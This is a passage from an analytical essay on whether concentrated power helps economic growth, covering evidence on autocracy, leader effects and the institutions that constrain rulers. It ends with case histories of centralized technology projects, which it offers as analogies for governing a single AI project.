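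The definition of democracy matters more in the 2025 paper by Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu. *The Personalist Penalty* repeats the 2019 method with eight ways of classifying regimes. A change to autocracy lowered income per person by between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent in the first year under five of the classifications, and had no significant effect under the other three. Where the paper found a penalty, it was concentrated in regimes controlled by one person or a small elite.

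Even the larger estimates are small compared with the differences in growth among autocracies. A 20 per cent gain spread over 25 years would add about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of growth across autocratic decades. The evidence that democracies grow faster is therefore weaker than the evidence that their growth varies less. The evidence gives even less support to the view that countries grow faster on average when they give up democracy.

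The fastest growers have nevertheless mostly been autocracies. Easterly counted ten developing countries that grew by more than 4 per cent a year per person between 1960 and 2008, and nine of them were autocracies. But so were most developing countries:

| Developing countries, 1960–2008 | Big success | Neither | Big failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 9 | 70 | 10 | 89 |
| Democracies | 1 | 12 | 0 | 13 |

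About 10 per cent of the autocracies were big successes, compared with 8 per cent of the democracies. The World Bank's Growth Commission studied countries that had grown quickly and concluded that such growth "requires strong political leadership". Easterly objects that this confuses the chance that a successful country is an autocracy (90 per cent) with the chance that an autocracy succeeds (10 per cent).

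The table has only 13 democracies, so the more striking difference in failures, 11 per cent of autocracies against no democracies, could be due to chance. If each democracy had the same 11 per cent risk of failure as an autocracy, there would be a 21 per cent chance that none failed. Knutsen's much larger set of decades is better evidence that democracies avoid the worst results.

Autocracies may also be better at some kinds of growth than others. A government that can ignore voters can hold down consumption and put the savings into factories and roads, which may help a poor country catch up quickly. Democracies seem to be better at adopting and spreading new technology, perhaps because people can argue and exchange ideas freely. If so, an autocracy would tend to grow fastest while it is catching up, and its advantage would shrink as it approached the technological frontier.

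## Whether individual leaders cause the spread in growth

Long-run growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and economists have usually attributed this to good and bad autocrats. Easterly compares that explanation with two others.

The leader explanation is that democratic institutions hold every leader to moderate results, while an autocrat can do great good or great harm. The system explanation is that some autocratic systems bring fast growth and others bring stagnation, almost regardless of who rules. For example, a regime that gives much of the population economic rights might do better than one that relies on terror. The shock explanation is that democracies cope better with shocks that originate outside politics, such as a world recession or a fall in the price of a country's main export. Their economies tend to be more diversified, and their institutions help settle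 the conflicts that a crisis sets off.

These explanations have different implications for putting one person or body in charge of something important, such as a single AI project. If the leader explanation is right, the outcome depends mostly on who gets the job. If the system explanation is right, it depends on the rules around the job, and appointing a good director to a badly designed body would achieve little. If the shock explanation is right, concentrating power adds risk without any benefit. Easterly compares democracy in that case to an investment with the same average return as autocracy but less risk.

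The three explanations also predict different patterns in the data. If leaders cause the spread, growth should change when the leader does. If systems cause it, growth should stay high or low through several leaders. If shocks cause it, good and bad years should alternate within the same leader's term.

### Deaths in office

Leaders often lose power because the economy is doing badly, so growth may change after they leave even if they had no influence on it. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of these deaths depends little on the economy.

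Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Assassins killed 28 of the 105 who died in office, and they left these out because an assassination may be a response to conditions in the country. The other 77 died of illness or in accidents. Of these 77 deaths, 57 had enough growth data and were not too close in time to another leader's death.

For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. They then asked whether these changes were larger than usual. If a country's yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ, ordinary ups and downs give the difference between two five-year averages a variance of 2σ²/5. If leaders also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of θ percentage points of growth, and each is independent of the last, a change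 of leader adds 2θ². Dividing the total by the ordinary variance gives:

Ratio = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

The ratio was 1.31 for all 57 deaths. With σ at about 6 points, θ is about 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. After five years, the economy would be almost 8 per cent larger than under an average leader.

The ratio was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, which makes θ about 2.1, and 1.00 for the 22 democrats, which is what ordinary ups and downs would produce. A result as strong as the autocrats' would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time on one of Jones and Olken's tests and 4 per cent on the other. They also repeated the analysis with false dates, five or six years before the real deaths, and found no unusual changes for autocrats.

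The difference is probably because other people can stop a democratic leader. Growth changed most after the deaths of autocrats who ruled without political parties, and Jones and Olken found no detectable change where parties existed. The effect was also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature. These groups are small, and the one without parties has only nine leaders. Every country in the study had a single government, so the countries differ in how many people inside that government could refuse the leader, which is the third sense of "centralized".

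The null result for democratic leaders is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test would also find no effect if each leader closely resembled the next, as may happen when a party replaces its own prime minister. Under two other ways of classifying regimes, one of the tests did find some effect of democratic leaders.

On average, growth hardly changed after a leader died. It rose by 0.4 percentage points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 after democrats died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore supports the idea that unconstrained leaders widen the spread of growth. It doesn't test whether autocracies grow faster, because it compares each leader with the next rather than comparing types of government.

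Even a clear change in growth after a leader's death may not be due to the leader alone. Mozambique's GDP per person shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized all private land and faced a guerrilla war. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, it grew by 2.4 per cent a year. His successor made peace with the guerrillas and introduced free markets and multi-party elections. The change of leader evidently mattered, but much of the improvement may have come through these changes to the political and economic system.

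The effects also seem to fade. Using the same leaders' deaths, Easterly found that about 65 per cent of the gap between a country's growth and the world average in the first five years disappeared in the next five, so an advantage of 1.5 points would shrink to about 0.5. Under Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's growth was 3 or 4 points above the world average for decades, much more than a typical leader effect could explain.

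### How much of the variation leaders explain

Deaths in office are rare, so Easterly also looked at leaders who left for any reason. He used data on 150 countries between 1858 and 2004 from Archigos, which records who effectively ruled each country. After allowing for good and bad years in the world economy, he split the variance of growth into differences between leaders' averages and variation within their terms.

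Average growth rates under different autocrats had a standard deviation of 5.72 percentage points, while yearly growth within their terms had a standard deviation of 6.30. Leaders therefore accounted for 5.72² / (5.72² + 6.30²), or 45 per cent, of the variance. In democracies the standard deviations were 4.42 and 3.97, and leaders accounted for 55 per cent.

Easterly counts this against the leader explanation, which predicts that leaders account for a larger share of the variation in growth under autocracy. But the autocrats' growth records differed more from one another in absolute terms. Their share was smaller only because growth within their terms was so erratic, which raised the total variation.

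Even so, 5.72 points greatly exaggerates how much the autocrats themselves differed. Luck inflates the spread of leaders' averages more than that of countries' averages, because leaders' terms are short. For two-year terms, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Easterly ran 1,000 simulations with the real dates of leaders' terms and random growth rates that no leader had influenced. The leaders' averages still had a standard deviation of 3.98 points.

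Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a spread of √(5.72² − 3.98²), or 4.1 points. The same calculation for democrats gives 3.6, so most of the apparent gap between the two kinds of leader disappears.

Easterly repeated the analysis with balanced panels, which include only countries with data for every year of a period. This avoids distortions from countries that enter or leave the data partway through, but it discards most of the sample. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points:

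| Source of leader data | Autocrats, measured | Autocrats, luck alone | Autocrats, remainder | Democrats, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archigos, 150 countries, 1858–2004 | 5.72 | 3.98 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Archigos, 50 countries, 1960–2004 | 3.85 | 3.57 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Jones and Olken, 75 countries, 1962–1999 | 6.52 | 3.46 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

The last row conflicts with Easterly's conclusion. In those countries, autocrats differed almost three times as much as democrats, and leaders explained 59 per cent of the variance under autocracy and 54 per cent under democracy. Allowing for lasting differences between countries barely changes this. However, when Easterly used the same list of leaders without requiring complete data, the measured figure for autocrats was only 3.29, and luck alone would produce 2.94. That leaves about 1.5 points instead of 5.5. The method cannot settle the question because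 its results depend so heavily on which countries have complete records.

All the remainders are probably too high. The simulations treat each year's luck as independent, but real booms and slumps last several years and can coincide with a leader's term. Leaders are also more likely to lose office after bad years, which makes the average growth of those who leave look worse.

In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) designed a test that handles long booms better. They measured how well leaders' identities explained growth, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders while keeping the length of every term. A long boom improves the fit about as much for the shuffled order as for the real one, so if the real order fits better, leaders probably matter. They found strong evidence that national leaders affect their economies, more so in autocracies. Using the same test, they found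 little evidence that chief executives affect company performance.

Easterly nevertheless thinks the shock explanation fits best, because most of the variation in autocracies occurs within leaders' terms and within countries. Growth was also no more persistent within autocrats' terms than within democrats'. The argument is convincing for volatility but less so for long-run growth, where good and bad years largely cancel out. Lasting differences in growth between autocracies are small compared with their yearly swings, but these differences had a standard deviation of 1.86 percentage points in Easterly's 1962–1999 sample. An advantage of that size, kept up for 38 years, would double a country's income relative to the average.

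Shocks could still explain part of the long-run spread if autocracies recover from them more slowly, as Imam and Temple's work on collapses suggests. Any remaining differences must come from leaders, systems or circumstances such as poverty and war.

### Which leaders made a difference

Evidence that leaders matter in general does not show which ones are good for growth. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) adapts a method that education researchers use to estimate how much individual teachers raise test scores. The adapted method removes whatever affected the whole region that year, then treats the rest of a country's growth as the sum of the leader's contribution, a lasting country effect and yearly noise.

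In simulations where each leader's effect was known, estimating it from average growth in office gave a typical error of 3.2 percentage points. Assuming that every leader had no effect gave a typical error of 1.5 points. Even the best method reduced the error only to 1.3 points, so growth figures provide little information about any one leader's effect.

That method starts from growth under the leader, subtracts part of the growth under the country's other leaders, and shrinks the result towards zero:

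Estimated contribution = ψ × (growth under the leader − γ × growth under the others)

Let L, C and N be the standard deviations of leader quality, country effects and yearly noise. If the leader ruled for T years and K others ruled for M years between them, the weights are:

γ = C² / (C² + N²/M + L²/K)

ψ = L² / (L² + C²(1 − γ) + N²/T)

For autocracies, including countries that changed regime, Easterly and Pennings estimate L at 1.35 points, C at 0.72 and N at 5.0. If an autocrat rules for ten years and five other leaders rule the same country for a total of forty, γ is 0.34 and ψ is 0.39. If growth is 5 points above the regional average under the autocrat and 1 point above it under the others, the autocrat's estimated contribution is 0.39 × (5 − 0.34 × 1), or 1.8 points a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.2 to 3.9, so even ten years of such growth would not rule out that the autocrat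 contributed nothing.

The same record would be better evidence in a stable democracy, where Easterly and Pennings estimate L at 1.04, C at 0.42 and N at 2.6. The estimate would be 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 4.0. Democratic leaders differ less, but their differences are easier to see because growth is less noisy.

The highest estimate in the real data is for Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until 1980. GDP per person grew by 9.56 per cent a year during his rule, and his estimated contribution was 3.25 percentage points. Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the contributions of only 44 leaders from zero, out of 646 with at least three years in office and complete data. The 44 include Lee Kuan Yew and Park Chung Hee but not Deng Xiaoping. Sixteen of them (36 per cent) are democrats, compared with 27 per cent of all the leaders. The journal version,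 *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), calculates the uncertainty differently and still finds autocrats "not much more likely" to stand out as good or bad.

The method gives odd results for some leaders. Dwight Eisenhower ranks among the worst partly because Europe was growing quickly while he was president. Deng's estimate is lower because China also grew quickly under most of its other leaders, although his reforms may have caused much of the later growth. The method can therefore give too little credit to a leader who permanently improves a country.

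Combining these estimates with Easterly's country data gives a rough idea of how much of the long-run spread leaders explain. Between 1962 and 1999, after subtracting luck, the variance of average growth was about 1.9 higher among autocracies than among democracies. Suppose that each autocracy had five leaders in that time and each democracy ten, with equal terms and independent quality. Leaders would then contribute 1.35²/5, or 0.36, to the variance among autocracies and 1.04²/10, or 0.11, among democracies. The difference is about a seventh of the 1.9 gap. With Jones and Olken's higher figure of 2.1 for autocrats and zero for democrats, the share would be almost half.

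Leaders contribute this little partly because good and bad rulers offset each other over time. If every autocracy had kept one ruler for all 38 years, leaders would contribute 1.35², or 1.8, even on the lower estimate, which is about as large as the whole gap. Differences between leaders therefore matter much more when the first leader is never replaced.

*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) counts autocrats with unusually high or low economic growth in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. If leaders made no difference, about 2.5 per cent of autocrats should have growth significantly above the benchmark by chance, and another 2.5 per cent significantly below it. Of the 661 autocrats, 3.3 per cent were significantly above, which is consistent with chance, but 6.8 per cent were significantly below, more than chance would explain.

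Part of this imbalance comes from the benchmark. Rizio and Skali estimated a separate effect for each autocrat but not for democrats, so in effect they compared growth under each autocrat with average growth in democracies. Growth under autocrats averaged about 0.8 points lower, which makes bad results more common and good ones rarer even if autocrats hardly differ from one another. The test shows that autocrats rarely beat democracies by a clear margin, but it is weaker evidence that bad autocrats differ from the average autocrat more than good ones do.

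Their comparison of growth before and after autocrats took office does not have this problem. Growth under the successful autocrats was not significantly different from growth in the five or ten years before they took office, so they seem to have inherited much of their success. Growth fell after the unsuccessful ones took power. This suggests that giving one person control raises the chance of very bad results more than the chance of very good ones.

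Autocrats were not even more common among the leaders with the fastest growth:

| Growth in office, among all leaders | Autocrats | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest fifth | 26.6% | 13.8% |
| Fastest fifth | 18.5% | 21.4% |

This is consistent with the finding that the fastest-growing countries have mostly been autocracies. That finding covers developing countries over several decades, whereas these figures include rich democracies and leaders with short terms.

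### Judging autocracy by its successes

Much of the reputation of benevolent autocrats comes from looking only at the countries that succeeded. In Easterly's count of developing countries, 10.1 per cent of autocracies were big successes, compared with 9.8 per cent of all the countries. The big failures were all autocracies, so looking only at them would make autocracy seem to lead to failure.

Successful autocracies also get more press coverage. Between 1960 and 2008, the *New York Times* published an average of about 42,000 articles on each highly successful autocracy and 5,700 on each failed one. China's size explains some of this gap, but a reader who judged autocracy by the examples that came to mind would still overestimate how often it works.

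Choosing which years to count makes the problem worse. The World Bank's Growth Commission selected countries that had grown quickly over any period of 25 years or more, which favours lucky periods. Luck varies more in autocracies, where Easterly estimates it can move even a 25-year average growth rate by about 2.3 percentage points in either direction. When he simulated the Commission's method, more than a third of the countries it picked were not among those with the fastest underlying growth.

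People also tend to credit leaders with results they did not cause. In one experiment Easterly cites, researchers randomly chose leaders for two groups of different sizes, whose members had to coordinate their actions. Group size caused the difference in performance, but observers attributed it to the leaders. Something similar may have happened with Chile under Augusto Pinochet. Commentators declared the country a growth miracle for 1977–1981 and again for 1984–1989, but between those periods it had a financial crisis and a severe recession under the same ruler.

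## Benevolence and constraints inside autocracies

Luck explains some of the autocracies that grew quickly, but probably not all of them. Some rulers may have wanted the population to prosper, while others may have promoted prosperity because they benefited from it. In some regimes, other people could also stop or replace a bad ruler.

### The Lee thesis

Voters can be impatient. When a government raises taxes to build ports, they pay at once but may not benefit until after the next election. An autocrat can accept the cost, ignore hostile newspapers and continue until the policy works. The economist Amartya Sen called this argument the "Lee thesis", after Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore.

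An autocrat may be able to do more for the population than an elected leader who cares about it equally, because the elected leader has to worry about the next vote. The thesis therefore does not require autocrats to be better people. Supporters can also restrict it to poor countries that may not yet have what an effective democracy needs. As Millemaci and colleagues acknowledge, China, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan all grew fast during long periods of autocracy.

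The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whom Knutsen quotes, replied that autocracies might do well as a group if Lee could run them all, but that a Mobutu or a Marcos runs them just as often. The Lee thesis includes no explanation of how a country would get a good autocrat. Autocrats also risk losing touch with reliable information. Some new democracies, such as Botswana, have made farsighted decisions.

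### Rulers who profit from growth

Even a selfish ruler may want a productive country. The economist Mancur Olson took the idea from the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but suppressed its bandits. Most people there apparently preferred Feng to the bandits. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. If roving bandits take everything they find, nobody has a reason to produce. A "stationary bandit", who expects to collect again next year, gains more by taking only part of what people produce, keeping other thieves out and paying for public goods that raise taxable income.

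How much such a ruler provides depends on the ruler's share of the economy, which Olson calls an "encompassing interest". A ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income will spend another dollar on roads only if it raises that income by at least three dollars. The country gains whenever another dollar of spending raises income by more than a dollar, so the ruler builds too few roads, but many more than a roving bandit would.

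The same ruler keeps raising taxes until the last dollar collected reduces national income by three dollars. A ruling majority that earned a third of national income in the market would stop sooner, because that last dollar of tax would also reduce its own earnings by a dollar.

These incentives depend on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose a factory is worth 100 and pays 5 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects thirty more years would collect 150 by leaving the factory alone. One who expects ten would collect only 50, so he would gain more by seizing it. Two equally selfish rulers could therefore produce very different growth.

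Olson also argued that fast growth under autocracy lasts only through the reigns of one or two dictators. An absolute ruler cannot tolerate an independent body with the power to install the next ruler, because that body could also remove the current one. Investors therefore cannot know who will rule next or whether that person will respect their property.

### When growth threatens the ruler

Another economist, James Robinson, objects in *When is a State Predatory?* (2001) that development can make a ruler more likely to lose power. He argues that infrastructure, for example, can make it easier for opponents to organize. A ruler with a larger stake in the economy gains more from growth but also loses more if overthrown.

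A simplified version of Robinson's model shows how the second effect can win. Two groups divide a national income of 100 a year, and they swap shares if the rulers lose power. A road would cost the rulers 1 and raise this year's income by 5, but add half a percentage point to the chance that they lose power for the next ten years:

| Rulers' share of income | Gain from the road, after its cost | Loss if overthrown | Expected loss from the added risk | Net result |
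|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 200 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 800 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The rulers with 60 per cent build the road and those with 90 per cent do not, the reverse of what Olson's argument predicts. Natural resources make this worse, because they make power more valuable without making roads more productive. An educated workforce has the opposite effect, since it raises the return on public investment.

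Several dictators with enormous stakes in their countries' economies still governed badly. Rafael Trujillo controlled about 85 per cent of the Dominican economy, and his fortune was larger than the country's annual GDP when he was assassinated in 1961. The Somoza family owned about a third of Nicaragua's economy, yet GDP per person grew by an average of 0.8 per cent a year under their rule, the lowest rate in Latin America. Ferdinand Marcos took a cut from almost every industry in the Philippines, including 50 cents on each bag of cement. The Philippines was slightly richer per person than South Korea when he took office in 1965, but only a third as rich by 1986.

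Robinson's account also covers some of the successes. South Korea and Taiwan had few natural resources and relatively well-educated populations. Their rulers feared communist revolts and responded with land reform, which made development less dangerous for them. On this view, rulers' self-interest produced good policy in Taiwan and bad policy in the Philippines.

### A score for benevolence

Millemaci and colleagues tried to distinguish benevolence from self-interest by looking beyond economic growth. A selfish ruler might promote growth and neglect areas such as health and education, so if some autocrats were unusually benevolent, their countries should do unusually well in those areas too.

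The study used six expert ratings of more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019 from Varieties of Democracy, a database on political institutions. Three cover whether leaders making important decisions give reasons, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The others cover whether public spending benefits everyone or only favoured groups, and whether everyone gets good basic schooling and healthcare.

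They combined the six ratings by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in the ratings as possible. The weights were nearly equal, so the result is close to a simple total. It captures 67 per cent of the variation, compared with about 17 per cent if the ratings had been unrelated.

Each country has a score for each decade. Democracies scored higher than autocracies in every decade, by about 0.9 to 1.6 standard deviations after adjustment for religion, legal tradition, geography and similar factors. In 2010–2019, Singapore, in twentieth place, was the only autocracy in the top twenty, and Paraguay was the only democracy in the bottom twenty. Turkmenistan, Bangladesh and Cambodia were also in the bottom twenty, although their economies grew by more than 5 per cent a year.

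Comparing whole distributions matters more for the autocratic gamble. Neither kind of regime has first-order stochastic dominance in growth, but democracy has it in benevolence. This means that for any given benevolence score, the share of democracies that exceed it is at least as large as the share of autocracies that do. Someone who wanted a benevolent government would therefore do better to pick a random democracy than a random autocracy, no matter how much they enjoyed risk.

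Millemaci and colleagues find that economic growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, but wider development does not. They conclude that fast-growing autocracies probably owe their growth to the regime's self-interest.

"No gamble" here means that autocracies lack the good extreme, but they still differ from one another. The six ratings, with growth for comparison, show how much:

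| | Autocracies, mean | Democracies, mean | Autocracies' standard deviation as a multiple of democracies' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (% a year) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Leaders give reasons | −0.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Leaders appeal to the common good | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Leaders respect counterarguments | −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Spending benefits everyone | −0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Equal basic schooling | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
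| Equal basic healthcare | −0.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Autocracies vary more than democracies on four of the six ratings, and on two of those four the difference in variation is nearly as large as it is for growth. But autocracies' average ratings are so much lower that even the better autocracies seldom match a good democracy.

### What outcomes reveal about motives

A government's record is an imperfect guide to what its leaders wanted. A selfish ruler may build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a kind one may run a state too poor or disorganized to provide healthcare. Indonesia built many rural schools under Suharto, which could count as evidence for either motive.

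The score may also be unfair to the kind of ruler the Lee thesis describes, who is supposed to do good by overriding short-sighted objections and would lose points for not respecting counterarguments. Millemaci and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the ratings for spending, schooling and healthcare. Democracies still scored higher at almost every level. However, this shorter score does not predict public investment. Increases in the full score tend to precede increases in investment, which is part of the evidence that it measures commitment to the long term.

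Other measures of health and education do vary more among autocracies than among democracies. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) found this for life expectancy and primary school enrolment among countries with similar incomes. Communist governments in China, Cuba and Vietnam were among the autocracies that did better than their incomes would predict. Millemaci and colleagues object that life expectancy changes slowly, so it partly reflects earlier governments. The objection is weaker for enrolment, which a government can raise within a few years. Whether autocracies vary more only in growth therefore depends on which outcomes count as development and whether those outcomes are adjusted for income.

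Well-governed autocracies may also be more likely to become democracies. South Korea and Taiwan now score well as democracies, so they no longer raise the average for autocracies. Millemaci and colleagues accept that this selection could explain their results, but only if it were strong.

Self-interest is not the only alternative to benevolence as an explanation for the gamble, since Easterly's shocks could also produce a wide spread of growth. Self-interest is also hard to test, because it depends on what rulers expected. The Somozas had a poor record even though they ruled for four decades, which seems long enough for Olson's incentives to work. But Robinson notes that such families may have expected to lose power at any moment and simply been lucky, which would make their record consistent with Olson's theory.

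### Personal rule and institutions

A regime's organization is easier to observe than its leader's aims. Blattman and colleagues distinguish personalist regimes, in which one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalized autocracies, in which a party, legislature or military structure limits the ruler. Mobutu's Zaire and Saddam Hussein's Iraq were personalist. Singapore, the country associated with the Lee thesis, was an institutionalized autocracy ruled through the People's Action Party.

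This differs from how harsh or undemocratic a regime is. China after Mao was a full autocracy with fairly strong institutions, while Venezuela under Hugo Chávez held competitive elections but concentrated power in the president.

Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. If the gap between the two kinds of autocracy lasted fifty years, an institutionalized autocracy would end up almost 60 per cent richer than a personalist one that started out equally rich.

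Yearly growth rates still varied substantially more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. Constraints on the ruler therefore appear to raise average growth without removing the spread. Because the rates are yearly, the spread includes volatility within countries as well as lasting differences between them.

Simple averages could mislead if, for example, personalist rulers tend to take over in countries that are already in decline. The regression by Blattman and colleagues therefore compares each country with itself over time:

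y = a × A + p × P + effects of the previous four years' y + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of GDP per person. A is 1 in any autocracy and 0 in a democracy, and P is 1 only in a personalist autocracy. The coefficient a is the gap between institutionalized autocracies and democracies, and p is the further gap between personalist and institutionalized autocracies. Including the previous years' incomes again controls for slumps before a change of regime.

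Blattman and colleagues found a significant penalty for autocracy as a whole under only five of their eight codings. Some codings depend only on whether parties compete in elections for the government, while others rely on expert ratings. The codings mostly agree, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.92, but they cover different countries and years. One, for instance, omits the Democratic Republic of Congo during its wars.

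Blattman and colleagues then combined some of these codings with six measures of personalism, in seven pairings. The table gives the estimated differences in GDP per person in the first year after a change of regime, in per cent:

| Measure of personalism | Institutionalized autocracy compared with democracy | Personalist compared with institutionalized autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's control over offices, party and army | 0.0 | −1.0 (significant) |
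| Same measure, another coding of autocracy | −0.1 | −1.1 (significant) |
| Number of bodies with a veto | 0.0 | −0.9 (significant) |
| Regime classed as personalist | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Leader's ties to party and security forces | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Formal constraints on the executive | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Concentration of power in the presidency | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Personalist regimes did significantly worse than institutionalized ones in three pairings, the same three in which they did significantly worse than democracies. This supports the view that any penalty for autocracy falls mainly on personalist regimes. But two of the three pairings use the same measure of personalism, and the six measures correlate weakly with one another (0.12 to 0.46) and differ on whether Mao was a personalist ruler.

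Institutionalized autocracies may still perform worse than democracies, despite the near-zero figures. In the first row, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.7 per cent, so the penalty could be as large as the one for autocracy as a whole.

Personal rule could slow growth because investors may fear that nothing stops the ruler from seizing their property, and because officials may hide bad news or owe their jobs to loyalty instead of competence. On the measure in the first row, personalist rule was associated with lower private investment and more riots. On the veto measure, it was associated with lower school enrolment, higher child mortality and a higher risk of civil war.

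### The power to replace a leader

Besley and Kudamatsu argue more specifically that an autocracy works well if insiders can dismiss a bad leader without losing power themselves. They call these insiders the "selectorate", which in China, for example, would be the senior members of the Communist Party.

Suppose that a bad leader's policies leave each insider worse off by 4, and that a replacement has an even chance of being good. Dismissing the leader then gives each insider an expected gain of 2. But if a rival group took over during the succession struggle, each insider would lose privileges worth 10. Dismissal is worthwhile only if the risk of a takeover is below 20 per cent. If the risk is higher, the insiders keep a leader they know to be bad, and the leader has no reason to improve.

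Even a selfish leader may choose good policies to keep the job if insiders can credibly threaten removal. The insiders don't need to be benevolent either, but the leader must be unable to bribe them or easily repress them. Bribery is harder when there are many insiders.

The model qualifies Olson's case for a secure ruler by requiring that the ruling group be secure while the leader is not. It also suggests that democracy usually does better, because elections give people outside the ruling group a say. But in a society so divided that voters support their own group's candidate however badly that candidate governs, a secure ruling group may discipline its leader better than voters would.

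Besley and Kudamatsu found that autocracies that did well in growth, health or education replaced their leaders more often than unsuccessful ones did. When a leader died of natural causes, the successful regimes also seemed able to choose a successor without losing power.

However, they identified the successful regimes first and then looked for each one's selectorate, which makes it easier to find one that fits the theory. Their strongest performers also include Chile's military dictatorship, but Blattman and colleagues classify Pinochet as a personalist ruler on most of the measures they use, so good results are evidently possible under personal rule.

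If this argument applies to a single AI project, the overseers' own position would matter as much as their formal powers. A board that could dismiss the director but would lose its own role by doing so might never use that power.

### Strong parties and weak legislatures

Knutsen's results for autocracies since 1789 support some of these ideas about institutions and contradict others. He compared each autocracy's institutions with its growth five years later, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for years that were good or bad worldwide. Single-party regimes grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than personalist ones and 1.2 points faster than monarchies. On a 0-to-1 scale of party organization, predicted growth was 1.8 points higher for regimes with the most organized parties than for those with the least organized.

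Legislatures gave the opposite result. Knutsen measured how well they could question, investigate and oversee the ruler. Moving from the weakest to the strongest oversight lowered predicted growth by about 0.9 points, though the evidence for this was weak. When he included the other institutions in the same regression, the reduction grew to 1.7 points and became statistically significant. But simply having a legislature was associated with slightly faster growth.

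He also found no link between growth and the share of the population whose support the regime needed, although those data end in 1920. The finding counts against a well-known theory that rulers who depend on many supporters provide more public goods because they cannot pay each supporter privately.

Knutsen does not consider any of these results conclusive. Growth may be a cause of a ruling party's strength as well as a result of it, and the regression that includes every institution might hide some of a legislature's benefits, such as making officials more impartial.

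In Jones and Olken's work on deaths in office, autocrats affected growth much more where there was no legislature. This may be consistent with the finding about legislatures, because the two studies measure different things. A legislature could limit a ruler's effect on growth, good or bad, without raising average growth. An organized ruling party may also be able to remove the leader and carry on governing, which few legislatures under autocracy can do.

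## Case histories of state-run and competing technology projects

Technology projects resemble a single AI project more closely than national economies do, because they have a director, a budget, a technical goal and sometimes a rival. But there are too few comparable projects, and they differ in too many ways, for a statistical test to isolate the effect of centralization. The eight cases below can show how centralization helps or harms a project, but not how often it does either.

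| Project | Who could decide and stop | Technical routes | Speed | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | The president, a small policy group and one general | Four for bomb material, two bomb designs | Later than first hoped, but four years before the Soviet Union | Two cities destroyed; a possible global risk that few people knew about |
| Soviet copies of IBM computers, from 1969 | Ministries and party leaders | One for most civilian machines | About seven years behind the originals | Dependence on foreign designs |
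| Lysenko's biology, 1948–64 | Stalin, then Khrushchev | One, by decree | Genetics largely halted for 16 years | A ruined science and bad farming methods |
| Apollo, 1961–72 | The president, Congress and NASA | One from 1962 | Met its deadline | Three astronauts killed in a fire |
| Japan's Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | The industry ministry | One main route | On schedule, but overtaken | About $400 million for little commercial use |
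| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Public agencies and a British charity | One, until a rival tried another | Two years early | Private rights that slowed some research |
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider, 1994–2008 | A council of member states | One collider, two main detectors | Three years late | An accident that closed it for 14 months |
| ITER fusion reactor, since 2006 | Seven members | One design | About 18 years late | Costs at least four times the first estimate |

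### Several routes under one authority

An atomic bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from nuclear reactors, or uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. In May 1942 American scientists were working on four ways to get them: separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, by centrifuge or with electromagnets, and making plutonium in a reactor. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), the scientific committee could not pick a favourite and recommended taking all four to full production.

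The favoured method for producing bomb material kept changing. According to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011), gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked best in December 1941. By November 1942, the project's leaders had cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking its parts, and the scientific committee had briefly considered relying entirely on electromagnetic separation. Within weeks, a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together eventually produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and reactors produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

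The economist Richard Nelson explained in 1961 why paying for several routes at once can make sense. In Nelson's example, which Scherer reworks, an air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of turning out well, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise it takes another 50 months and $100 million. The air force can build several prototypes at once and finish the best one:

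| Prototypes at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Chance of the slow outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | 60% |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | 36% |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | 22% |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | 8% |

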